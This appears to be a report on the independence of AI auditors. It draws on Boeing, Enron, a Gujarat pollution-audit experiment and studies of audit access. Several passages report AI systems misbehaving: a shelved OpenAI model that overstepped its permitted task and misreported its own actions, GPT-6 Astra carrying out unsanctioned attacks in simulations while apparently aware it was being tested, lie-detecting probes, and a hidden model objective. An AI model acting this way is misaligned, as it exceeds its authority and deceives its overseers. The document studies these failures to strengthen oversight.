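Boeing carried out the 2016 survey while its engineers were certifying the 737 MAX. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* on that aircraft describes the results, which a whistleblower supplied. Of the people who reported undue pressure, 80 per cent had experienced it more than once. Their comments mentioned workload, schedules and confusion over having two roles. In October 2019, the committee asked Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, about the 39 per cent who reported undue pressure. He answered that 97 per cent of employees in the survey understood how to report it. The chief engineer said that Boeing trained managers in how to treat these employees, and that the FAA had audited the company's follow-up and agreed with it. Knowing how to report pressure doesn't prevent it, and neither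 reply explains why so many people had felt it despite the training.

The 35 per cent figure from the 2021 interviews represents about 11 people, though Levin's *Boeing employees’ safety independence is under scrutiny by FAA* gave only the percentage. The employees' descriptions are more useful than that figure. The pressure wasn't necessarily overt and could come from other engineers who wanted to stay on schedule, according to Fox Business' *FAA to review Boeing employee reports of pressure over safety issues*. Stars and Stripes (2021) reported that Boeing reminded managers to respect the unit's independence and supported the FAA's plan to survey everyone in the unit.

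The 2022 figures look much better, but an outside firm ran that survey and worked on the questions with the FAA, so some of the fall may come from the change in method. The starting point is also uncertain, since Gates's *Boeing reports safety oversight improved, though some engineers remain wary* gives 44 per cent for 2019. Eugene Soltes, the Harvard professor who ran the 2022 survey, said that people who reported interference mostly cited older examples. He added that about 20 per cent of employees at any large multinational report a fear of retaliation, but that is a weak defence when the employees' job is to object to unsafe aircraft. Mike Dostert, a retired FAA safety engineer, called the result "terrible".

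#### Whether the pressure changed decisions

Internal auditors can feel pressure without giving in to it. One employee told the FAA in 2021, "I feel undue pressure but I stand up to it." According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the FAA alleged that Boeing pressured ODA staff or interfered with their inspection of a 787 in February 2020, but also said the staff had done their job properly.

In other cases a correct finding had no effect. In 2012, when the 737 MAX's new flight-control software activated in a simulator, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond and found the result "catastrophic". The House Transportation Committee found that Boeing did not tell the FAA about this test. The software later contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people.

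Pressure continued after the reforms. The FAA (2025) proposed $3.1 million in fines for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. Most concerned factory quality, but in one case a Boeing employee pressed an ODA member to sign off a 737 MAX to meet a delivery date. The member had already determined that the aircraft did not comply.

Boeing is an imperfect guide to AI companies. Investigators examined it closely because two of its aircraft had crashed, so its problems may be worse than average. But its engineers have a regulator that interviews them and can fine their employer. An internal auditor at an AI company who has no such regulator to turn to may find it harder to resist interference.

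### OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Researchers had raised concerns during internal testing, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), which cited The Wall Street Journal. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026) reported that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations. One measured whether it stayed within the task it had permission to do, and the other measured whether it reported its own actions accurately. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) adds that the model did not check back for further directions.

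OpenAI's decision to scrap Astra 6.1 over internal test results is good evidence that companies don't always overrule their own testers. The decision was also costly. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, notes that it came a day before OpenAI's developer conference and that some users promised to switch to Anthropic. In August, OpenAI also paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, after internal evaluations of an upcoming Astra model could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

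The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lets the company's leaders ignore a finding. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and the leaders "can approve or reject" its recommendations while a board committee oversees them. The leaders didn't use this power in September, but outsiders can't tell how often they have used it, because a release that overrides the testers looks like any other release.

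OpenAI also set the standard itself. It says that GPT-6 Astra, the earlier model that it did release, went through a process in which a failed alignment evaluation can block even internal use. Yet Jackson reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than previous OpenAI models. The model often seemed aware that it was in a simulation, so the result may overstate what it would do in real use. Even so, a model can apparently meet OpenAI's standard and still worry an outside tester.

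Jackson credits OpenAI for the decision to delay but argues that no private company should make it alone, partly because competitors may take advantage. That argument is persuasive even if OpenAI's testers are excellent, because their success in September depended on leaders being willing to listen. A rival with equally good testers could still launch.

### How well the protections work

Gomez and colleagues propose that an in-house audit team have a direct line to the board, be separate from the product and safety teams, and have no pay or other incentives tied to a launch. They draw these proposals from banking and professional standards and do not measure their effects at AI companies.

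#### Reporting to the board

Letting auditors report directly to the board makes it harder for a product manager to edit a report or punish its author, but it helps much less if the board doesn't respond. In February 2019 Ed Pierson, a former senior manager at Boeing's 737 factory, wrote to every member of its board about schedule pressure, exhausted staff and quality problems. Nobody on the board replied, and less than three weeks later a second 737 MAX crashed. Dennis Muilenburg, Boeing's chief executive at the time, later said that the company had looked into Pierson's concerns and reported back to him, which Pierson denies.

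The case has limits as evidence. The House Transportation Committee found nothing linking the production problems Pierson had identified to either crash. Pierson had also retired by then, whereas a chief audit executive would meet regularly with the board and be harder to ignore.

A company can also fail to follow its own reporting lines. The FAA said that, between November 2017 and July 2019, employees in two of Boeing's ODA units answered to managers who did not hold approved ODA management positions, according to the Flight Safety Foundation.

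#### Protected budgets and cooling-off periods

A board could approve the audit budget for several years and forbid managers to cut it. This would protect auditors from an annoyed executive but not from a new owner. Musk dissolved Twitter's board when he took over, so a budget that only the board could change would probably not have saved its ethics team. Hiring an outside firm to do the internal audit removes the pressure on auditors' careers but makes them depend on the company for their next fee.

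A cooling-off period would require an engineer who helped design a safeguard to wait before auditing it, so that nobody judges their own work. A witness told the Senate Commerce Committee that he had to test engines on the FAA's behalf while also preparing the same engines to pass. Cooling-off periods would be difficult for AI companies because many of the few specialists able to audit a new model will have helped to build it. A one-year wait would also span about six releases at OpenAI's recent pace.

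#### A contact outside the company

Boeing is the closest thing to a before-and-after test of these protections. A 2020 US law required the FAA to assign advisers to ODA staff, and each ODA member at Boeing got a named contact at the FAA. Boeing also moved much of the certification work under specialist supervisors. Reports of interference were much less common in the 2022 survey, but so many things changed at once that nobody can attribute the drop to any one reform.

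An expert panel later reviewed seven surveys and conducted more than 250 interviews. According to the FAA, the panel found that ODA staff still doubted whether Boeing's reporting systems would protect them from retaliation. AVweb's *Report Raps Boeing Internal Safety Oversight* notes that this fear persisted despite the restructuring.

#### Whistleblower laws

California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the most serious safety risks. Developers may not punish them for telling the authorities, or a manager who can investigate, about a specific and substantial danger. The largest developers must also give them a way to report anonymously. These provisions are narrow, so an auditor who found that a hiring tool marked down older applicants would have to rely on other laws.

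Whistleblowers do reveal findings that companies have kept to themselves. Haugen supplied Meta's research on teenage girls, and another whistleblower supplied Boeing's 2016 survey. It is less clear how well the law protects people like them. In 2024 SPEEA, a union for Boeing engineers, said two ODA members had received damaging performance reviews after they refused to give in to heavy pressure from the company. Boeing said its investigators had found no retaliation. One of the engineers appealed against the review, and the union asked for the report that Boeing had given to the FAA. According to SPEEA (2024), Boeing refused, and the union filed a labour complaint to obtain it.

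## How choosing and paying an outside auditor affects its independence

An outside auditor usually depends on the company it audits for its next contract, though not for a salary or a promotion. Under the auditee-pays model, the company chooses the auditor and pays the fee. This is how listed companies buy financial audits and how many food producers and factories buy safety and environmental certificates. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, knew of no market for third-party audits that worked differently.

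### Why leniency can pay

Suppose the hiring-tool vendor asks three firms to quote for a bias audit. It can ask about their methods and pick the firm most likely to pass the tool. That firm knows a harsh report may lose it the client. Auditors often have to choose between two defensible tests, so the firm can choose the milder one without anyone suggesting anything dishonest. If enough companies choose auditors this way, a firm gains business by being known as lenient. It also has little reason to do expensive work, since a client that mainly wants a clean report won't pay extra for a thorough one.

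Other industries provide a good deal of evidence that choosing and paying an auditor affects its independence. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) reviews studies of car emissions tests, which found that drivers who could choose their testing station chose lenient ones and tended not to return to stations that had failed them. Some credit rating agencies take their fees from the companies they rate, and others from investors. A study cited by Duflo and colleagues compared how the two kinds of agency rated the same companies and found that the ratings differed more when the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

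An auditor's familiarity with a client and its sales of other services can have similar effects. The review by Raji and colleagues reports that, in nearly 17,000 audits of suppliers, inspectors were more lenient with sites they had inspected before. Testing stations that had more to sell to car owners were also more likely to pass cars that broke the emissions limits. However, one study of expert reports on company takeovers found no loss of quality when the experts hoped to sell other services. Changing auditors also often has a drawback, because a new one has to learn how the client works.

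AI evaluators have another reason to be lenient besides payment. Brundage and colleagues point out that an outside group needs the developer's cooperation to test the next model, so it may avoid findings that would end that cooperation. A nonprofit funded by donations could feel this pressure as strongly as a paid firm.

### Reputation, liability and Arthur Andersen

The usual reply is that an auditor's business depends entirely on its credibility. If the public discovers that it passed a bad product, its reports become worthless to every client, and investors or customers may sue. On this view, a sensible auditor would rather lose one client than risk losing them all. According to the University of Washington, finance professor Jonathan Karpoff argued after the Enron scandal that the value of a law-abiding reputation prevents fraud better than tighter regulation.

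Enron was the seventh largest listed company in the United States when it filed for bankruptcy in December 2001. The Journal of Accountancy reported that its auditor, Arthur Andersen, kept a whole floor of staff at Enron all year. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002) found that the board had let Andersen provide internal audit and consulting services while also serving as outside auditor. Andersen therefore risked having to check its own work, and a critical audit could have cost it several kinds of income at once.

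A committee of Enron's board concluded that Enron's auditor, Andersen, had failed in its professional duties and had not told the board of its concerns about the company's dealings with partnerships linked to Enron executives. C.E. Andrews, a senior Andersen partner, dismissed the committee's report as "nothing more than a self-review" meant to shift the blame, according to CNN Money's *Enron scathed in report* (2002). Andrews had a point, because one member of the committee had chaired the board's finance committee. Senators, who had subpoenaed over a million pages of documents, also faulted the board for failing to keep its auditor independent.

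Coffee (2002), in *Understanding Enron*, explains why concern for their reputations did not stop auditors from going along with clients' misconduct. Coffee calls auditors gatekeepers, professionals who stake their reputations on information that investors can't easily check. During the 1990s, the expected legal cost of going along with misconduct fell while the expected benefit rose. In an interview with Multinational Monitor (2002), Coffee said that it would once have been irrational for an auditor to risk its name for a client that brought in less than 1 per cent of its revenue. Later, firms began using audits to meet executives and sell them consulting, which made each client worth much more.

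American companies corrected their published accounts an average of 49 times a year from 1990 to 1997, and 156 times in 2000. Coffee told Knowledge at Wharton that this showed auditors had been ignoring problems for several years. That is plausible, though corrections could also rise because of stricter checking.

Andersen was punished over Enron only after Enron's employees had lost their jobs and much of their retirement savings. Democracy Now! reported in *Money and Connections Bought Enron Power* that Andersen dismissed the partner in charge of the audit over the destruction of thousands of documents. Prosecutors indicted the firm in March 2002, and it collapsed. Morrison (2004), in *Rush to judgment*, argues that the public blamed Andersen before knowing the facts and that the facts did not support the charge. If so, reputation is an even poorer safeguard, because undeserved blame can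 destroy an auditor.

Concern for reputation probably does less to keep auditors honest in AI than in finance. A bankruptcy eventually exposes false accounts, but a job applicant rejected by a biased hiring tool may never learn that it was biased, and the auditor's other clients may not either. There are also few frontier developers, so an auditor that specialises in them can't spread its income over many clients.

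After Enron, Congress limited the other services that auditors could sell to the companies they audit, and set up a board to oversee auditors. Three former heads of the US securities regulator also wanted companies to change audit firms regularly, but Congress required only that the partner leading each audit change regularly. Companies still paid their auditors.

### An experiment with pollution auditors

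Duflo and colleagues ran the best available test of changing who chooses and pays the auditor. They worked in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, where the High Court had introduced compulsory environmental audits in 1996. Factories with a high potential to pollute had to hire a certified firm, which visited three times a year to measure pollutants in their air and water emissions and reported to the state regulator.

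The scheme already had safeguards. Audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years running, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its certificate. Yet regulators, auditors and factory owners all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were probably skipping measurements.

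#### What the researchers changed

The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers chose about half of them at random for a new system, which ran through 2009 and 2010, and left the rest under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
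- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings. Auditors knew about these back-checks but not when or where they would happen. The typical one came ten days after the audit visit.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The more accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

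Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked plants under the old system unannounced, so that the researchers could compare reported pollution with actual pollution in both groups.

#### What happened to the reports

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine solid matter in smoke. The back-checks found that 59 per cent did. Most of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where they would show compliance without looking suspiciously good.

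| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particulate readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Back-check readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limits | 29% | about 5% |

The new system therefore cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. These firms reported more pollution at the plants they audited under the new system, so the improvement did not come simply from better auditors replacing worse ones.

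#### What happened to the pollution

About six months after the last audit visits, the researchers measured emissions at both groups of plants. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary between plants.) Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution. Capping the readings from a few very dirty plants in the comparison group lowers the estimated reduction to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

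The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts in pollution and many of them stayed above the limits. The way the regulator punished plants helps explain why the dirtiest ones cut most. When its own inspectors found a plant slightly over a limit, it threatened closure or cut off the electricity in fewer than 10 per cent of cases, compared with over 70 per cent for plants at more than ten times the limit. Honest reports therefore put the worst polluters at the greatest risk of punishment. The experiment doesn't show what accurate audits would achieve under a regulator that never punishes anyone.

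#### What remains uncertain

The researchers introduced the four parts as a package because they had too few plants to test each part separately. Reported pollution under the new system jumped when the bonus for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect, but other things may also have changed that year. The parts also seem to depend on each other. An assigned auditor may still invent measurements if the fee is too low to cover them. A well-paid auditor whom nobody checks can keep the extra money instead of spending it on measurements. And if plants still choose their auditors, an audit firm may accept the risk of a back-check to keep its reputation for leniency.

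Duflo and colleagues estimate, very tentatively, that the new system cost $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300. Two years may be too short to tell how well it lasts, since auditors and back-checkers could eventually start to collude. Missing audits also remained a problem, as about 30 per cent of the plants under the new system filed no report in each year.

### What carries over to AI

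The finding most likely to carry over is that the same auditors can behave quite differently when someone other than the audited company chooses, pays and checks them. A regulator could randomly assign auditors from an approved list to hiring tools, pay them from a common fund and have a second team repeat some of the tests. Repeating tests could even be easier than in Gujarat, where the river water being tested flows away, because a vendor can store a version of its model and the test data for a second auditor to run exactly the same test months later. Someone would have to make sure that the stored version was the one customers were using.

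Gujarat's auditors measured quantities that everyone had agreed on. The limit for particulates was 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and two competent teams with the same equipment should get similar readings. Some AI audits come close to this. If a law defines bias as a ratio between the pass rates of two groups, a second auditor can recalculate the ratio from the same records. But there is no agreed unit for how likely a model is to help with a cyberattack, or for how well a company's managers handle warnings, so two honest auditors could disagree about both.

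Paying auditors a bonus for accuracy would be risky if accuracy were judged by whether they matched a second team. They would have a reason to guess what that team would say and leave out an unusual concern, even a correct one. For audits that rely on judgement, reviewers could instead check whether the auditor ran the promised tests, kept the evidence and gave reasons for its conclusions.

Random assignment also needs enough auditors. In the first year of the experiment, 42 firms audited the plants. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide work full-time on evaluating the safety of frontier AI, and many of them specialise in one kind of danger. A random draw could send an expert on biological weapons to audit a company's financial chatbot. Drawing at random from auditors qualified for the job would be more sensible, if there were enough of them. Duflo and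 colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year in fields where they take a long time to learn a client's systems, as they surely do in frontier AI.

The state's pollution board also cooperated with the experiment. It approved the changes and had its own staff on the study team, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*, by the funder 3ie. No AI regulator has run a similar experiment.

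### Remedies that keep the company as payer

Brundage and colleagues would prefer to end auditors' direct financial dependence on developers, but they also propose safeguards while it lasts. Auditors' fees should never depend on the result, and auditors should keep audits separate from consulting. They should also disclose their financial and advisory ties to the company, ideally in a public register.

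Disclosing an auditor's conflicts of interest costs little and lets readers discount its report, but it may not make the auditor any stricter. In Gujarat, everyone knew that the plants chose and paid their auditors, and the false reports continued for years.

#### Limits on dependence and shareholdings

In other fields, an audit firm's independence is usually considered at risk if one client provides more than 10 or 15 per cent of its fees. Brundage and colleagues doubt that AI auditors could meet this standard, and the arithmetic supports their doubt. If all clients paid equal fees, a firm would need at least seven to keep each one's share below 15 per cent and eleven to keep it below 10 per cent, and there may not be eleven frontier developers willing to hire it. The firm could also take on other work, such as auditing hiring tools. Raising the limit would make it easier to meet, but would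 allow firms to depend more heavily on a single client.

Owning shares can also compromise an auditor's independence, and many AI experts have worked for a developer and still own part of it. An auditor with a large holding could lose far more from a damaging report than they earn in fees. Brundage and colleagues would bar the person who leads an audit from directly owning shares in the company, and would require everyone else on the team to disclose theirs. This compromise is meant to avoid excluding too many experts, but it lets a specialist who holds the company's stock write a crucial part of the report. Former employees of a private company may also be unable to sell their shares quickly.

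#### Cooling-off periods

Brundage and colleagues want a waiting period for people who move between developers and audit firms in either direction, since an auditor who hopes to join a developer may not want to annoy a future employer. If a long wait would exclude too many people, a recent employee could work on one narrow technical question in an audit led by someone else.

A company could abuse this exception by having a nominal leader sign whatever the former employee wrote. Brundage and colleagues suggest requiring lead auditors to sign their findings personally, a practice that has improved results in financial auditing. A signature gives the leader something to lose but doesn't guarantee that they understood the work.

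#### Standard contracts

Most outside assessments of AI developers take place under private contracts negotiated one at a time, and sometimes the public doesn't learn who the assessor was. A developer can therefore compare auditors by their methods and by how much control they will give up. Standard terms would make it harder to choose an auditor for giving up control, because every auditor would have the same minimum rights over access and reporting. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations founded in December 2025, has published a first standard, which includes a duty to disclose financial dependence. OpenAI has published excerpts from its own agreements with testers.

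Under the auditee-pays model, standard contract terms can protect an auditor that wants to be strict, but no contract can stop the developer from choosing a more lenient one.

### Letting someone else pay

Brundage and colleagues list insurers, business customers, a regulator-run fund and an industry-wide levy as possible payers, alone or in combination. They do not recommend any of these options yet, because there is so little evidence beyond the Gujarat experiment, but they wanted progress on alternatives by the end of 2026. Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that assess AI, and two work for a company that insures it, so they have an interest in a larger market for audits. It is therefore somewhat reassuring that they do not present any payment model as proven.

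They are most interested in insurers and regulators. An insurer that must pay for accidents wants an accurate estimate of the risk and has no reason to reward a flattering report. But it cares mainly about losses that its policies cover. The hiring-tool vendor's insurer would care about bias that could lead to a lawsuit, and much less about bias that nobody was likely to prove. It could also exclude the most dangerous risks from the policy and stop worrying about them.

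Customers who use a model in hospitals or banks have a direct interest in whether it works, but they would have to organise, since each would prefer that another customer paid for the audit. A levy or a regulator's fund avoids this problem because every developer has to contribute. This arrangement is closest to the Gujarat system if the fund also chooses the auditor. If developers paid into a common pool but still chose their own auditors, they could pick lenient ones.

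A regulator may also want a mild report, for example if it has already approved the product or its government hopes to attract AI companies. Changing who pays the auditors removes one source of pressure, but somebody still has to check their work.

### Blind spots that the company and its auditor share

An auditor can be free of all these pressures and still miss what the company missed. This risk is growing because auditors now use AI. Suppose the vendor built its hiring tool on a particular language model, and the auditor asks the same model whether the tool's rejections look reasonable. If the model undervalues applicants who took several years off to raise children, it may approve rejections that the auditor should question.

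Ghanem and Al-Bander use the term "substrate" for the components that an AI system depends on, including the model, the data used to shape its behaviour, its software tools and its safety filters. Two systems that share a substrate tend to fail together.

Let *a* be the probability that the company misses a fault and *b* the probability that the auditor misses it. If their misses are unrelated, the chance that both miss it is *a* times *b*. If they tend to miss the same faults, the correlation *r* between their misses is above zero and the chance is higher:

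P(both miss) = *ab* + *r*√(*a*(1 − *a*)*b*(1 − *b*))

The second part follows from the definition of correlation. It is the extra probability of a joint miss, over and above what chance would produce. If each side misses 10 per cent of faults, *ab* is 0.01 and the square root is 0.09, which gives these results:

| Correlation between misses | Faults that both miss | Share of the company's misses that the auditor catches |
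|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90% |
| 0.44 | 4.9% | 51% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 45% |
| 1 | 10% | none |

The auditor misses 10 per cent of faults overall in every row. But when the correlation between its mistakes and the company's is 0.5, it is only half as useful as it would be if their mistakes were unrelated.

The figure of 0.44 comes from a study in which nine AI models, from seven model families, judged AI-generated text. They made the same mistakes so often that they were equivalent to only about two independent judges. Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate the number of independent opinions as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*), where *n* is the number of judges and *r* is the correlation between their errors. At a correlation of 0.5, even a thousand judges would be equivalent to fewer than two independent ones. Auditing is a different task from judging text, so the figure for audits could be quite different.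 But the study suggests that buying models from several vendors may provide fewer independent opinions than it seems to.

Human reviewers can also miss the same problems. In an older software experiment, programmers independently wrote 27 versions of the same program, and the versions failed together much more often than they would have by chance. Some problems are hard for everyone. An auditor who recently worked for the developer may also share its assumptions about what could go wrong, which is another reason for a cooling-off period.

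#### Grading three kinds of independence

Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore add two scales to their grades for who controls the auditor. One covers the substrate and the other the evidence, because records that the company could alter can also mislead an auditor.

| Grade | Substrate | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Same model, tools and safety filters | The AI system's own account of what it did |
| 1 | Different version of the model, some shared tools | Logs that the AI system can't change but its provider can |
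| 2 | Different model family, vendor and tools | Records that reveal any later change |
| 3 | No shared AI components | Records that also reveal whether somebody invented them in the first place |

An audit's overall grade is the lowest of its three grades. An auditor appointed by a regulator gets a 0 if it uses the company's own model and relies on that model's account of its actions. If either side won't disclose what its systems run on, the substrate grade can't exceed 1.

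Ghanem and Al-Bander then use a mathematical model to compare several arrangements for auditing an AI agent that checks invoices. They calculate how often the auditor's AI would find a fault the agent had missed, and how often the auditor would then report it. In the model, an outside firm using an AI from the agent's model family would find and report 8.9 per cent of the hardest kind of fault, compared with 51.6 per cent for an internal team using different AI systems and well-protected records.

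These percentages come from numbers the researchers chose, not from measurements of real audits. The researchers assumed that an internal team reports 60 per cent of what it finds and an outside firm 90 per cent. With the same assumptions about detection, the internal team would have to suppress nearly nine in ten of its findings before the outside firm did better. With a less optimistic assumption about how different the internal team's AI systems are, its result drops to 30.6 per cent, still more than three times the outside firm's.

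The model also leaves out anything human auditors discover themselves, which could matter more than the choice of AI. An outside firm whose staff read the invoices would not be limited to 8.9 per cent. The comparison is therefore little help in deciding whether to hire an internal or an external auditor, but it does give good reason to ask either of them which AI systems they used.

The overall grade can also mislead. In the same model, the internal team gets an overall grade of 1 because of its reporting line, yet it finds more than an arrangement that scores 2 on all three scales. Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge this and want auditors to publish all three grades. A buyer of the hiring tool could then see whether the auditor's weakness was its employer, its software or its evidence.

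## What outside auditors are allowed to see, test and publish

An outside auditor who can only send test applications to a hiring tool can find out whom it rejects, but usually not why, or whether the vendor already knew. Even honest, well-paid auditors can't vouch for what they haven't seen. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) made this argument when, as far as the public knew, companies let outside auditors of their leading models do little more than ask questions and read the answers.

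### What each kind of access can reveal

An auditor with black-box access chooses the inputs and sees the outputs, which is enough to discover that a hiring tool passes 60 per cent of men and 40 per cent of women. But the tool may combine a biased model with a filter that corrects some of its scores, and Casper and colleagues point out that auditors can't examine such parts separately with black-box tests. A vendor that learns which applications the auditor will send can also correct the tool's answers to only those applications.

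Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the raw score behind each decision. Suppose the tool passes older and younger applicants equally often, but the older ones pass by only a small margin. A black-box test would show no difference. With the raw scores, the auditor could see that a slightly higher pass mark would reject many older people.

White-box access lets an auditor inspect the whole model, including its weights, and retrain it. The auditor can calculate which small change to an input would alter the output most, instead of guessing. Retraining the model on a few examples can also show whether it still has a dangerous ability that the developer taught it not to use. Casper and colleagues also suggest checking what information a model holds internally. If nobody can tell from its internal activity whether a user is conservative or liberal, the model probably isn't adjusting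 its answers to the user's politics. The same method could show whether the hiring tool still infers an applicant's sex after the vendor has removed the names. Black-box tests offer much weaker reassurance, because the model might still fail on an input nobody has tested.

An auditor who can examine every part of a model still cannot see how the company made it. That requires access to training data, code and the results of internal tests, which Casper and colleagues call "outside-the-box" access. They cite researchers who examined widely used training datasets and found hateful and sexual content, including child abuse material, that others had overlooked. An auditor with the hiring tool's records might find that the vendor defined a good applicant by the ratings of a handful of managers.

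Records can be incomplete too. A log may contain one good test result, and an engineer may admit in an interview that the team ran the test five times and kept the best. That engineer may not know whether executives read a warning about age bias and released the tool anyway, but minutes and decision logs could show this. Brundage and colleagues add that auditors need this wider view because companies keep many versions of their models. The public version may behave best, while staff use an internal one with fewer safeguards.

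Cen and Alur (2024) argue in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that auditors should have at least black-box access but often don't need full access. Black-box evidence comes from the system's actual behaviour, so a company can't easily dispute its origin. The same test also still works after engineers replace the model, which helps outside auditors keep up with new versions. Cen and Alur accept that such tests can't reveal a developer's intentions or whether it followed good practice.

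One proposal is to decide on further access by treating the audit as a statistical test. The auditor starts from a presumption, for example that the tool doesn't discriminate, and sets how strong the evidence must be to overturn it. The company then has to provide whatever access is needed to collect that evidence. This works well for a claim about pass rates but is harder to apply to a claim such as "the company takes warnings seriously", which has no agreed measure.

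### How much access, data and computing power auditors need

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured how much access helps an auditor in three simulated audits. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to act as the auditor. They varied how far each probe could see into a model, how many queries or transcripts it had, and how large it was, which represented computing power. The results showed when an auditor can make up for poor access with more data or a bigger probe.

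In one task, the probe estimated a model's fairness gap, the difference between its average predictions for two groups:

gap = |average prediction for group A − average prediction for group B|

In another task, it had to catch a developer who secretly reported the model's response to a different input. The hiring-tool vendor could do this by returning a similar man's score when the auditor submitted a woman's application. The third task was to tell when a language model was lying. The researchers scored both detection tasks on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

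| Task | Models audited | Effect of seeing further into the model | Effect of more data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate a fairness gap | 1,650 small classifiers | Error fell by 0.01 to 0.03 | Error fell by 0.04 to 0.10 with larger probes |
| Catch swapped answers | 1,500 small classifiers | Average score rose from 0.50 to about 0.69 | Helped up to about 100 queries per model |
| Detect lies | Four language models | First internal layer added 0.13, later ones 0.01 or less each | Going from 100 to 3,000 transcripts added 0.17 without internal layers and 0.06 with them |

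The fairness result makes sense because the gap depends only on the model's outputs, and looking inside the model doesn't enlarge the sample used to estimate it. If about half of each group passes, an auditor who tests 50 men and 50 women has a margin of error of roughly 20 percentage points on the gap. With 5,000 of each, the margin is about 2 points.

Swapped answers are a bigger problem for outside auditors. When the probe had only the model's yes-or-no decisions, it did no better than chance, no matter how many queries it used. A company that wanted to cheat could therefore offer unlimited black-box testing with little risk of being caught. In practice, an auditor has other defences, such as buying the product anonymously and comparing its answers with those given in the audit. The experiment may also overstate how well internal access works, because the probe learned from labelled examples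 of cheating and the simulated developer did not try to forge the model's internal activity.

Even a little access to a model's internal layers helped a lot with lie detection. A probe with one layer and 100 transcripts scored 0.92, slightly better than one with 3,000 transcripts and no internal layers. With full access and the most data, probes averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on but only 0.67 on other kinds. For one kind of lie, more internal access made the results worse, perhaps because the probe had learned the signs of a particular lie too closely.

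Goyal and colleagues conclude that rules should specify access, data and computing power together, based on each audit's purpose. That is sensible for the hiring tool, where more applicant records could be more useful than the model's weights. The evidence for frontier models is weaker, because the classifiers in the first two tasks had only five input features and none of the tasks involved documents or interviews. The paper also cites an experiment in which a team with a model's weights and training data uncovered a hidden objective, while a team limited to ordinary queries did not.

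The length of access also matters, since an auditor who gets a model's weights for two days may learn less than one who can query it for two months. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) classify access by how much of a model outside evaluators can reach, what they learn about it and how long they have. They report that outside evaluators often get limited access in all three respects, and could miss fewer dangers if they had more.

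### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues grade frontier audits by how much confidence they justify. Their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) differ in what auditors see and in what they still have to take on trust:

| Level | Time and access | What the auditors take on trust | Feasibility as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of a model, some internal documents | Most of what the company tells them | Already possible, and the best of current practice |
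| AAL-2, moderate | Months; some model internals, samples of logs, decision records, interviews across the company | That the samples are typical and the company is not actively deceiving them | Early to mid-2026, with investment in protecting secrets and standardising methods |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; all models, staff and safety decisions | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Not yet; possibly early 2027 |
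| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, inspections of hardware, several audit teams | That nobody has a method of cheating unknown to well-funded experts | Not yet; possibly late 2027 |

At AAL-1, an auditor might report that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, it could report that it had repeated the company's tests and confirmed that the company followed its release rules. It would also check that the model it tested was the one customers were using. Only the top two levels are meant to catch a company that is hiding something, such as an undisclosed training run. Brundage and colleagues think that AAL-4 might one day help the United States and China verify each other's compliance with safety standards.

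They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Under that advice, auditors would for now assume that even the leading companies are not lying. That is a serious limitation, but hiding it would be worse, and readers can at least tell from the level which assumption they are making.

A high level means that the auditors are confident in their conclusion, even if that conclusion is that the company's safeguards are terrible. Some findings can still be reliable at a low level. For example, an auditor with complete and reliable selection records can measure a hiring tool's bias precisely without seeing the model.

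### How companies shape audits through contracts

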